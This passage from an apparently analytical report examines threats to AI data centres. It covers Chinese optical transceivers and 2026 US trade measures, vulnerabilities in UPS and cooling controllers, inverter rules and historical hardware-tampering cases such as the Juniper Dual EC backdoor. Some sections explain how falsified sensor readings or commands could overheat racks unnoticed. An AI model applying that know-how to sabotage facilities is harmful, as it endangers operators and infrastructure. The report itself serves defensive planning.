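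Apparently no laboratory has publicly demonstrated a hostile 800-gigabit module doing any of these things. Fusion Worldwide, an electronics distributor, says nobody has publicly reported a confirmed case of a Chinese transceiver supplier gaining access to data. The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that no module contains a kill switch, since an unused one would leave no incident to report. An independent laboratory could usefully extract the firmware from a sample of common modules and publish its findings.

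### How many modules 100,000 accelerators need

The number of modules depends on the network's design. Suppose each accelerator has one 400-gigabit connection, and the network has three layers of switches, each with enough capacity for all the accelerators to send at full speed. Each layer then needs the equivalent of 100,000 connections. An 800-gigabit switch module can serve two connections, while each network card needs its own module.

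| Position | Modules |
|---|---|
| Network cards | 100,000 |
| First-layer switches, facing the cards | 50,000 |
| Both ends of the links between the first and second layers | 100,000 |
| Both ends of the links between the second and third layers | 100,000 |
| Total | 350,000 |

The total would fall to 200,000 modules if copper cables connected the cards to the first switches, and rise to 600,000 if every connection needed its own module at both ends. Storage links, spares and connections between buildings would add to each of these totals, so a few hundred thousand is a fair estimate.

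Published figures are difficult to compare with this estimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) says one NVIDIA GB200 cluster needs nearly 18,500 transceivers but does not give the number of GPUs, so the figure cannot be scaled up. It also says a typical AI data centre has millions of transceivers. At 3.5 modules for each accelerator, one million would serve nearly 300,000 accelerators, so "millions" fits the largest sites better than typical ones.

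With 350,000 modules, ordinary failures happen every day. If 1 per cent failed each year, technicians would replace nearly ten a day. A saboteur could quite easily hide a few deliberate failures among them, and an operator would need to compare failure rates by maker, model and firmware version to notice.

### Market shares that count different things

News reports give China's share of the transceiver market as 56 per cent, 60 per cent or two thirds. These figures measure different things.

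| Share | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 56% | Chinese makers' share of global contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | TrendForce |
| About 46% | Share of global capacity held by Chinese exporters serving North America | TrendForce |
| About 60% | Chinese makers' share of revenue from data-communication transceivers | Counterpoint |
| Nearly two thirds | Chinese makers' share of units | Counterpoint |
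| Over 60% | Innolight's and Eoptolink's combined share at 800 gigabits and above | LightCounting |

The TrendForce figures come from I-Connect007, and the LightCounting figure comes from The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026). The headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) wrongly describes the 56 per cent as "global market share", when it is a share of factory capacity, not sales. If Counterpoint's two figures cover the same products, the average Chinese module brings in about a quarter less revenue than the average module from elsewhere.

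The Chinese firms Innolight and Eoptolink control over 60 per cent of the global market for the fastest optical transceivers, which is the more relevant share for an AI data centre. Picarsic and de La Bruyère apply that figure to the whole market, where the two firms' share is smaller. Counterpoint gives Innolight about 27 per cent of data-centre transceiver revenue and puts the American company Coherent second with about 17 per cent. Eoptolink comes third, so the two Chinese firms together must have less than 44 per cent.

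Zhongji Innolight is the largest maker of optical transceivers. The Wire China (2026) lists Google, NVIDIA, Huawei and Alibaba among its customers and says it earned 90 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside China. In the first quarter of 2026, the United States provided 61.7 per cent of its revenue, or roughly 12 billion yuan, according to The Next Web. This gives the company a strong commercial reason not to sabotage its products, but that reason is a weaker guide to what it would do under an order from Beijing during a war.

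A buyer cannot avoid the company just by reading the label. Fusion Worldwide says NVIDIA does not make its own optics and gets about 60 per cent of its 800-gigabit modules from Innolight and Eoptolink. Both companies have built large factories in Thailand, so many of the modules come from outside China. Chinese modules, in turn, depend on American and Japanese lasers and American DSPs.

Operators can limit the damage from a single maker's modules by using the same maker at both ends of each link. A link needs a working module at each end. Suppose one maker supplied 27 per cent of a cluster's modules, and all of them failed. If they were scattered at random, about 47 per cent of the links would fail, because only 53 per cent (0.73 × 0.73) would have two working ends. If each link used one maker's modules at both ends, only 27 per cent would fail. Many training jobs would stop in either case,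 but the network with matched modules would be much easier to restart at reduced size.

### The American dispute of 2026

US restrictions on these companies began with the 1260H list, which names firms the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. In October 2025 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended adding eight firms, including Innolight and Eoptolink, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Pentagon added Innolight in June 2026, and the company denied the designation, according to Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026). Fierce Network says the listing stops government contractors from buying Innolight's products, but it does not stop private cloud companies from buying them.

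On 4 August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, to prevent data theft, malware and disruption at US data centres. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, adds that officials hoped to put the ban into effect within the year but might still change or drop it. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, also report the deliberations, which three industry officials described to them.

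Innolight responded that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). Innolight's shares still fell by as much as 16 per cent on 5 August. On the same day, China announced trade countermeasures and barred the American firm Compliance Testing LLC from doing business in China because the firm worked with the FCC. Beijing presented these measures as a response to earlier US restrictions, such as the one on drones.

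Schuman found security consultants divided over how seriously to take the danger, though they agreed that the concern was valid and, so far, hypothetical. Part of the disagreement may come from treating data theft and mass failure as a single risk, when there are good technical reasons to doubt the first and good reasons to worry about the second. Two network equipment vendors who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network suspected that Washington's real aim was to remove a chokepoint in the supply of critical equipment. That aim would justify action even if no module were compromised.

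In mid-September the news seemed to reverse. Citing the South China Morning Post, 권 (2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*) reported that the FCC's final equipment rules had left transceivers out. Lee and Cheng (2026) had a similar headline, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. Some readers took this to mean that the FCC had abandoned the import ban.

The reports concern two separate measures, the draft ban and the final rules. The final rules are the component rules described earlier, which target parts from certain companies on the Covered List. *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that the FCC adopted them on 22 July and scheduled official publication for 11 September. The FCC adopted these rules two weeks before Reuters reported the draft ban, so publishing them could not show what had happened to that draft. Publication confirmed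 only that Innolight and Eoptolink were not among the companies named.

The component rules can still affect transceivers. A new module with a chip from a listed company such as HiSilicon could fail to get authorisation, whoever assembled it. In *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, Li (2026) says the FCC's wider framework, including its proposals on firmware and design ownership, creates new compliance risks for transceiver makers.

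Separately, on 25 September the Republican senators John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and the Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego introduced a bill to keep Innolight's and Eoptolink's transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. Agencies would get five years to comply, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026), a Reuters story. The commerce and defence secretaries could extend the ban to other companies. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026) describes the target as the government's most sensitive national security systems. The bill would not restrict ordinary commercial AI clusters.

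| Measure | Effect on transceivers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list | Limits purchases from Innolight by government contractors | In force since June |
| FCC component rules | Block new devices with certain listed companies' parts | In force since 13 October |
| Reported FCC import ban | Would block new Chinese models | No published text reported |
| Senate bill | Would exclude two makers from sensitive federal systems | Introduced, with no vote reported |

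The bill's supporters argue that Beijing could use the modules to disrupt access to American AI tools and cloud services. This is the more plausible technical danger, but a five-year deadline is long for a threat that the bill's sponsors consider serious, and most of those AI tools run in commercial data centres that the bill does not cover.

### Replacing Chinese supply

Counterpoint does not expect Western makers to be able to absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Vendors interviewed by Fierce Network estimated that a rushed American operation would take two to three years and that moving the whole supply chain might take five to ten. These estimates are compatible because adding production in Malaysia or Thailand would be quicker than building an industry in the United States. American companies have started expanding. Coherent, for example, signed a letter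 of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $50 million towards a chip plant in Texas.

One of the vendors said a ban would "effectively halt progress" on data centres in the United States. That probably overstates the effect of a ban on new models. Equipment that already has FCC authorisation normally stays on sale after its category joins the Covered List, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Operators could therefore keep buying current 800-gigabit modules while next-generation 1.6-terabit modules ran short. The vendor also has a commercial interest in keeping its suppliers. ITI, the technology trade association, made the argument in more measured terms in a letter of 13 August, asking the FCC not to list transceivers because of the possible effect on data-centre construction.

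Price is another obstacle. The same vendor says customers expect to pay 5 to 7 per cent more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers think the premium would be closer to 25 per cent.

The scope of a ban would matter as much as its date. TrendForce's view, reported by I-Connect007, is that the draft left several terms unclear, including "new models" and what makes a manufacturer Chinese. A rule based on ownership would cover Innolight's modules from Thailand, but one based on the place of assembly would not. A rule covering every component would be much more disruptive, because most lasers come through China, according to a vendor cited by Fierce Network. Fusion Worldwide says China also controls about 70 per cent of refined indium, a metal used in the lasers of both Western and Chinese modules. China could respond to a ban by restricting those materials, which would leave the new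 factories outside China short of them too.

Newer equipment designs place the optical parts closer to the switch chip, either in the same package (co-packaged optics) or nearby on the same board (near-packaged optics). TrendForce expects that restrictions could extend to these products and to the switches that contain them. 华尔街见闻 reports that Google ordered 12 million near-packaged modules from two Chinese makers in April 2026, 60 per cent from Innolight and 40 per cent from Eoptolink. An operator can replace a suspect pluggable module with another maker's in seconds, but replacing optics built into a switch may mean replacing the board or the whole switch.

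## Monitoring, power and cooling controllers

An intruder can stop a training run without touching the servers or switches by using the power and cooling controllers to shut off the electricity or coolant. These controllers hold no model weights, so a thief would value them mainly as a way into other systems. The computer security team is often not responsible for them.

### The equipment that runs the building

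Sensors throughout a data centre measure temperature, humidity, coolant flow and electric current, and detect leaks. Controllers act on the readings. A building management system, the software that coordinates a site's mechanical and electrical equipment, sets the controllers' targets and shows staff the results.

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps servers from crashing during a power cut by running them from batteries, through an inverter, until the generators start.

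In liquid-cooled racks, coolant carries heat from the cold plates to a coolant distribution unit. This unit regulates the coolant's flow and temperature and passes the heat to a separate water loop, according to ASME's *Critical Cool Down*.

| Equipment | Normal job | What a false reading or command could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures conditions | Make a controller respond to conditions that do not exist |
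| Building management system | Coordinates cooling, power and fire systems | Change many systems at once |
| Rack power unit | Distributes electricity to servers and may switch outlets | Cut off a rack |
| UPS | Bridges the gap until generators start | Turn off everything it feeds |
| Battery controller | Disconnects unsafe cells | Disconnect good cells, or leave bad ones in use |
| Coolant distribution unit | Sets coolant flow and temperature | Overheat several racks |

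### From sensor to valve

Suppose a coolant distribution unit should supply liquid at 40°C. Its controller reads the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts a valve that admits cold water from the building. A simple rule might be:

*valve opening (per cent) = 60 + 5 × (measured temperature − target temperature)*

If the coolant warms to 46°C, the controller opens the valve to 90 per cent. As the coolant cools, the valve gradually closes again. An intruder can interfere at several points in this loop. The table shows the result when the true temperature is 46°C.

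| What the intruder changes | Valve opening | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 46°C |
| Sensor reading, lowered by 8 degrees | 50% | 38°C, apparently normal |
| Target, raised to 50°C | 40% | 46°C, below the target |
| Command to the valve | Closed | 46°C and rising |
| Controller's firmware | Anything | Anything |

A false sensor reading is particularly hard to detect because the controller works correctly and staff see nothing wrong on the screen. However, the GPUs have their own temperature sensors, which report through the servers. An operator who compares the two sets of readings could notice that the chips are getting hotter while the reported coolant temperature is not rising.

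Electrical equipment uses similar control loops. A UPS measures the incoming voltage and switches to its batteries when the voltage drops. If a battery controller falsely reports a full charge, staff may not find out until the next power cut.

### How long a rack lasts without cooling

The time available depends on how much heat the rack produces and how much material can absorb it:

*time = heat capacity × permitted temperature rise ÷ power*

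Claroty, which sells protection for industrial equipment, reports in its study *State of CPS Security* that one rack can produce more than 100,000 BTU of heat an hour, or about 29 kilowatts. AI racks can produce much more. Four of the 33-kilowatt NVIDIA power shelves described earlier would supply 132 kilowatts at full load, nearly all of which would become heat.

If the pumps stop, the coolant stops moving and only the material near the chips absorbs much heat. With 10 kilograms of water and 40 kilograms of copper there, the heat capacity is about 57 kilojoules per degree. If the rack can warm by 20 degrees before it has to shut down, that material can absorb 1,144 kilojoules, which a 132-kilowatt rack produces in about nine seconds.

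If the pumps keep running but the building's cold water supply stops, all the coolant in the loop can absorb heat. The second row of the table assumes 200 kilograms of coolant per rack.

| What stops | 29-kilowatt rack | 132-kilowatt rack |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant pumps | 39 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Building water only | 9.5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The masses and the permitted temperature rise are assumptions, and a real rack could differ from these results by a factor of two or more. GPUs also slow down as they overheat, which gives them more time. Even so, nobody could reach a failed pump in time to keep the job running, and a large training run might not have time to save a checkpoint. Processors and GPUs normally cut their own power at a fixed temperature, so a sudden stop is the most likely result and permanent damage is less common.

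The calculation also shows why the pumps for dense racks need battery power. If the UPS powers the servers but not the pumps, the servers could overheat before the generators start.

### Bought with the building

Operators often buy power and cooling equipment through the construction contract. Engineers specify its capacity, efficiency and delivery date, and a contractor chooses a product that meets the specification. Before handover, a team tests whether the pump delivers enough coolant and the UPS carries the load. A product can pass these tests without anyone asking who writes its firmware or who can log in to it.

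Part of the problem is that the equipment looks mechanical. Coolant distribution units are "often mistaken for passive infrastructure", according to Digitalisation World's *CDUs*.

Responsibility is also unclear after the building opens. CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* notes that a UPS may be the job of the IT department, building operations, industrial maintenance or an outside monitoring contractor. Each group could reasonably assume that another has checked it.

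Equipment can also gain a network connection later. Many UPS units come without one, and the customer buys a communication card separately. A security review at purchase might find an isolated machine that a maintenance contractor connects a year later. Grant Geyer, Claroty's chief strategy officer, told CIO Influence that companies often put building systems on the network "without thinking about the cybersecurity implications". Geyer has a commercial interest in saying so, but CISA's list of possible owners makes his claim believable.

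Securing these controllers is cheapest before the construction contract goes out to tender, when security staff can still add requirements for firmware, passwords and remote access. Once the equipment is installed, replacing it may mean shutting down part of the site. Some controllers have been running for ten or twenty years, much longer than any AI server is likely to stay in use.

### Flaws in a UPS card and a cooling controller

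In 2025 Claroty found two critical flaws in network cards for UPS units made by Vertiv, an American company. Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* describes how the researchers bought a second-hand card, powered it on a bench and got into its control page without knowing the password. An administrator can turn off the UPS's output from that page, which would cut power to everything connected to it. The second flaw could let an intruder run software on the card.

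The researchers could not afford a UPS, so they tested the card without one. Their test demonstrated control of the card, but the effect on a data centre is inferred from what the card can do. The inference is strong because turning off the UPS's output is one of the card's ordinary functions. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (2025) rated both flaws 9.8 for severity and said the agency knew of no attacks that used them. Vertiv has released fixes. Claroty did not count how many of these cards were reachable from the internet.

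Claroty also studied the Trane Tracer SC+, a controller that manages cooling in data centres and other buildings. Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* reports five flaws, which Trane fixed in a version released on 1 March 2026. The most serious gave an intruder full control through a login meant for Trane's support staff. Another let anyone who could reach the controller crash its main program. The researchers also found passwords for Trane's remote services that were the same on every controller.

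The support login is off by default, and the most serious flaw can be exploited only if someone has turned it on. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* repeats Claroty's warning about "complete control" without mentioning this condition, which makes the danger sound more general than it is. The flaw that crashes the controller does not depend on the support login.

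Similar products have had such problems for years. In 2023 the security company Trellix reported four flaws in CyberPower's software for managing data-centre equipment and five in a Dataprobe rack power unit. An attacker could combine the flaws to take full control of both products, and might then reach other systems through them.

### How many devices an intruder could reach

Early counts covered only equipment exposed to the public internet. IT Brew's *Data center products like power management systems can be ticking time bombs* (2023) reports that the security company Censys found more than 2,600 exposed power switches in 2021. *Thousands of Data Center Management Apps Exposed to Internet* (Burt, 2022) reports that another company, Cyble, found over 20,000 exposed management programs and related products, many still using factory passwords.

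Claroty's survey is more useful here because it covers about 750,000 devices inside large data centres. Of these, 174,577 belonged to power, cooling and other building systems. Only 993 of those (0.57 per cent) were directly exposed to the internet, although Claroty gives the figure as 0.4 per cent. Another 32,157 (18 per cent) were "one hop away", meaning they communicated with a system that had a risky connection to the internet.

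| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building management systems | 39,335 | 266 | 14% |
| Power monitors | 29,954 | 0 | 20% |
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 41% |
| Cooling systems | 3,695 | 1 | 33% |

To take control of a device that is one hop away, an intruder would first have to break into the system in between, and a firewall might still block the final step. Claroty's customers may also not be typical.

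But once an intruder gets that far, many controllers are poorly protected. Claroty found that 88 per cent of building management systems and 86 per cent of UPS units used insecure protocols. The most common are Modbus and BACnet, which in their usual forms do not check who sent a command. An intruder who can reach such a controller may therefore not need to exploit a software flaw, in which case patching will not help. BACnet has a newer, encrypted version, but the equipment at both ends must support it.

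CISA and the US Department of Energy say that intruders have gained access to internet-connected uninterruptible power supply (UPS) devices, often with default passwords, but do not say that the intruders cut anyone's power. Claroty also repeats a claim by the Russian hacking group Killnet that it had access to 120,000 UPS devices in April 2026, but this number is the group's own.

### Undocumented radios in inverters

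In 2025, news reports described undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. A hidden cellular radio would let an outsider reach the equipment without going through the operator's network and firewalls.

Some later accounts treat the matter as settled. In *The New Reality For Canadian Critical Infrastructure Planners*, Oates (2026) calls the devices "hardware-level backdoors" that could help an attacker collapse an electricity grid. Oates, a lawyer, does not name a manufacturer or model, give the number of devices, or describe a test. He also places the radios "within the firmware", which cannot be right because a radio is a physical part.

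An undocumented radio may have an innocent explanation. A manufacturer might use one circuit board in several products and leave an unused radio on some of them, or omit the radio from the manual by mistake. To determine whether it is a backdoor, an investigator would have to establish whether the radio had power, an antenna and a working network subscription, and whether the firmware accepted commands through it. Even if it is not a backdoor, it should worry a buyer, because it means the product's documentation is incomplete.

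There is better evidence that a manufacturer can turn off inverters after selling them. The US government cited a case in which a foreign maker did so remotely after a commercial dispute with a distributor, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*. A manufacturer can do this through an ordinary support connection, so a buyer who looks only for hidden radios could miss the more likely route.

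### The American inverter listing

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced power inverters to its Covered List, part of a wider move towards restricting whole product categories. As with other categories on the list, the ban generally applies only to new models.

A group of national security agencies made the decision, and the FCC had to carry it out. The agencies said that the United States depends on foreign inverters, so an interruption in supply could harm its economy. They also said that remote connections could let foreign firms turn inverters off, collect data or give their governments access.

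The first definition covered many kinds of connected power equipment. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, expected it to affect many industries because battery backup systems, including those in data centres, contain inverters.

On 20 August, on instructions from the Pentagon, the FCC (2026) narrowed the definition to grid-connected inverters with a remote connection or a place for one. An inverter counts as grid-connected if its maker intends it to run in parallel with the public grid and sometimes send power back. The notice confirmed that wired connections count. It also exempted inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit.

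An ordinary data-centre UPS supplies its own servers and sends nothing back to the grid, so on this wording it falls outside the listing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says only that such equipment is "less likely" to be covered. A UPS or battery system that sells power to the grid could be covered if it is a new foreign-produced model with a remote connection. Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Produced Power Inverters* says that leaving out the network card may not exempt a model, because the definition includes inverters designed to accept one. It adds that the FCC has excluded rectifiers, which only turn alternating current into direct current.

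The Pentagon reasoned that an inverter with no connection to the grid can cause only "local impacts which can generally be managed on a local system level". That is sensible for protecting the grid, but an attacker targeting an AI company might need to disable only one data centre, and the narrowed listing does little to prevent that.

The test for "foreign-produced" is also a weak guide to who controls an inverter. A product made in the United States counts as domestic if American parts account for more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components. If an inverter's parts cost $10,000, up to about $3,500 worth could be foreign. The communications board that gives remote access might cost $50, so it could easily be foreign. The FCC's separate component rule would cover the board only if it came from certain listed companies.

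Manufacturers can apply for an exemption until 1 January 2028. Stoel Rives' *It Happened*, an alert from another law firm, criticises the process for depending on a commitment to manufacture in the United States rather than on security. This is a little too strong, since Morrison Foerster lists the product's security risk among the factors officials consider, but a plan to build an American factory does not make an inverter's firmware safer.

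### The order on grid equipment

An executive order of 26 August 2026 could reach further. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage grid. The secretary must first find both a link to a hostile or sanctioned country, such as China or Russia, and a serious risk. The link can be through hardware, firmware, maintenance or remote access. The secretary can also impose conditions on equipment already in use, including its removal.

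The order covers UPS systems, batteries and backup generators only when they are used in the grid's substations, control rooms and power stations, so it does not seem to cover a UPS beside a server hall. It is less clear whether it covers such equipment on a large campus with its own high-voltage substation or power station.

| Data-centre equipment | FCC listing | Order of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
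| UPS that feeds only the servers | Outside | Probably outside |
| Rectifiers in a rack's power shelf | Outside | Probably outside |
| Connected battery system that exports power | Covered if a new, foreign-produced model | Possibly covered |
| Controllers in the campus's own high-voltage substation | Outside | Possibly covered |

In a separate alert, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the order may raise "direct questions" about some data-centre batteries, controls and UPS systems. The order already applies to transactions begun after 26 August, but the Department of Energy has until 24 December to publish its rules, so buyers have to decide now without knowing which suppliers the department will reject.

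Industry groups support the aim but want to restrict equipment based on what it can do, not where it comes from (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). The Vertiv flaws support their argument because Vertiv is an American company. But restrictions based on function would not address dependence on foreign supply, which was one of the government's two reasons for listing inverters.

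### Defences that do not depend on the controller

The most reliable protection is a safety limit that works without software. A thermal switch can cut a rack's power at a set temperature, whatever the controller reports, and a spring can open a cooling valve when its control signal disappears. An intruder on the network cannot reprogram either one. These devices prevent damage but not interruption, so an attacker who only wants to stop a training run may trigger them deliberately.

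Manual override lets staff run a pump or breaker by hand. It should physically disconnect the controller, because a button on the controller's own screen may not work if the firmware is malicious. In the example above, someone already standing beside the valve might be able to act within two minutes, but not within nine seconds. Manual control is better suited to restarting the site and keeping it running while engineers investigate.

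A one-way data link, or data diode, sends readings out of the control network and physically cannot carry anything back. In a typical design, the sending side has only a light source and the receiving side has only a detector. This suits power monitors, which mostly send readings, but not equipment that staff must adjust remotely. Updates also need another route, such as a technician bringing a checked file. The link does not stop false readings from being sent out.

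Remote access for suppliers should be off until somebody needs it. Trane's support login was badly designed, but it was off by default, so customers who never turned it on were protected. CISA's *Trane Tracer* repeats the company's advice to keep its controllers on a separate network with no ports open to the internet, and to use a secure remote access service when necessary. An operator can go further by opening access for a single repair, recording the session and closing access afterwards. Repairs may then take longer, and a supplier may object if its warranty depends on constant monitoring. A one-way link can often resolve that objection, because the supplier still receives readings but cannot send commands.

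None of these network controls would stop a cellular radio inside the equipment. To find one, the operator has to open a sample unit, compare its parts with the documentation and check for radio signals while it runs. The physical inspection matters more because a dormant radio may transmit nothing during the signal check.

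## Recorded cases of tampering and intrusion

Only a handful of public cases show that somebody altered equipment before it reached the buyer, so an operator who opens a new controller to look for a hidden radio is guarding against something with few confirmed precedents. Intruders have, however, entered hundreds of organisations' networks through ordinary flaws in products that nobody had tampered with.

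### Interception in transit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the best-documented interception. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The head of an NSA department explained in the newsletter that staff intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment, installed "beacon implants", resealed the boxes and sent them on to the customers. According to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014), the accompanying photograph shows an NSA team working on a Cisco router.

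This is strong evidence because it is the agency's own account. *Der Spiegel* published a fuller version of the same document in January 2015, and *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a passage from it about a successful implant. The implant, in equipment bound for Syria's national telecoms company, made contact after several months and unexpectedly also gave the NSA access to the country's mobile network. The passage does not name the equipment's maker, so it is evidence of the method but not of a weakness in Cisco's products.

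Cisco denied any part in this. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* states that the company does not work with any government to weaken its products, and that the published material identified no specific Cisco product or technique. The denial does not contradict the newsletter, since someone can open a box in transit without the maker's help. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses, which hide the customer only from an agency that cannot see the order records.

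### The altered code at Juniper

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Customers used these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. The code could let an intruder decrypt that traffic or log in as an administrator.

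Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the change from dozens of ScreenOS versions. The VPN's keys depended on Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had designed. Dual EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. A secret number *d* relates them:

*P = d × Q*

There is no publicly known feasible way to work out *d* from P and Q, but someone who picks *d* first can choose a Q to match. With 30 bytes of the generator's output, that person can try 65,536 candidates to find its internal state, then predict its next output, including the numbers used to generate the VPN's keys. In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's Q and changed the expected answer in the self-test so that the test still passed.

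The intruder built on earlier mistakes. Juniper had meant to disguise Dual EC's output with a second generator, but a programming error kept it from running, and the laboratory that certified the product did not notice. The device also sends a random number in the open at the start of each connection. The same 2008 release lengthened that number from 20 bytes to 32, which happened to reveal enough for the attack. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made those changes.

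The researchers put their own constant into a real NetScreen device and decrypted connections they had recorded. The altered generator's output looked the same as before, so testing the output would not have revealed the change. Juniper distributed the intruder's constant in official releases for about three years. A second change, present in an April 2013 release, added a fixed password that gave administrator access. Customers received these malicious changes in releases from the vendor, which signature checks are designed to accept.

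Juniper admitted the tampering and outsiders found it in the firmware, but the culprit is less certain. Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden that it blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained access to its source code, and that it does not insert backdoors itself. Bloomberg Law's *Juniper Mystery Starts to Clear With Hackers, U.S. Role in View* (2021), as copied to the BreachExchange mailing list, reports that two people involved in Juniper's inquiry and an internal document attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The article also says the group returned in 2014, which conflicts with the password's appearance in April 2013 unless the 2014 date refers to something else. CyberScoop reported that nobody had publicly confirmed who broke in.

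The article also quotes Juniper employees as saying that the Pentagon tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC. The Pentagon declined to discuss this. If both accounts are right, one government encouraged the use of a weak design that another took over.

### The pagers of 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese officials soon counted at least 37 deaths and about 3,000 injuries. Somebody had hidden explosives in the devices before delivery. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

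The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which denied making them and said that a firm in Budapest was licensed to use its name. Hungary's government said the firm was a trading intermediary with no factory in the country. Former Israeli agents later told CBS that their service had worked through shell companies and that Gold Apollo had not known. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had checked pagers by passing them through airport scanners, which raised no alarm.

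The case shows that a state can pose as a supplier well enough to satisfy a suspicious buyer, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. A company that orders thousands of servers directly from a major maker is much harder to deceive this way. The closer parallel in a data centre is buying a small part, such as a replacement pump controller, from an unfamiliar firm licensed to use a familiar brand.

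### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Counterfeiters have probably put more fake equipment into American government networks than any spy agency has. In May 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida dealer, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment through at least 19 companies and many online shops. According to the Justice Department, suppliers in China and Hong Kong had altered old, cheaper and sometimes discarded devices to look like new, more expensive ones. Some ended up in hospitals and schools, and others in military systems that supported fighter jets and bombers.

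In an earlier case, a court sentenced a Texas dealer in 2010 to 51 months in prison for trafficking in counterfeit Cisco interface converters, a forerunner of today's optical transceivers. He intended to sell the converters for use by US Marines in Iraq.

These convictions are good evidence of fraud, but prosecutors did not accuse either man of spying. In 2020 the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco switches that were found when a software update stopped them working. Both bypassed Cisco's checks for genuine equipment, one apparently through a previously unknown flaw in secure boot. F-Secure found no backdoor. The counterfeits still put buyers at risk because they arrive with their protections already broken and may fail or be unable to install security updates. A spy with access to the same dealers could also have got counterfeit equipment into sensitive networks.

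### The disputed Supermicro report

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. The implants allegedly worked through the BMC and reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources.

The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple said it had never found malicious chips or deliberate hardware manipulation in any server, and Amazon said much the same about Supermicro boards in its systems. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its motherboards, including types named in the article, and announced in December that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its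 report and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

Nobody has publicly produced an altered board in the eight years since. If the implants had reached almost 30 companies, one would probably have surfaced, so the report is weak evidence that the attack took place. Engineers generally agreed that such an implant was possible, but the BMC flaws described earlier offer an easier way to get the same access.

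### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a Chinese espionage campaign that became public in 2024. The intruders breached the American carriers AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and reached the systems that carry out court-authorised wiretaps, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026).

The intruders exploited publicly known flaws in network products, so they did not need to tamper with any equipment before delivery. The advisory that IC3 published in August 2025, on behalf of agencies in 13 countries, lists flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies. One of the Cisco flaws dates from 2018. The agencies had seen no use of a zero-day, which is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. The list may be incomplete, because the agencies called the first point of entry "a critical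 information gap". Once inside, the intruders changed routers' access rules, copied traffic with the ordinary mirroring command and built tunnels to carry data out.

The security company Hive Pro (2025) puts the total at more than 600 organisations in 80 countries, including 200 in the United States. The number of networks is unknown because an organisation can have many. The agencies linked the activity to three Chinese companies that supply the country's military and intelligence services, but the Chinese government denies responsibility.

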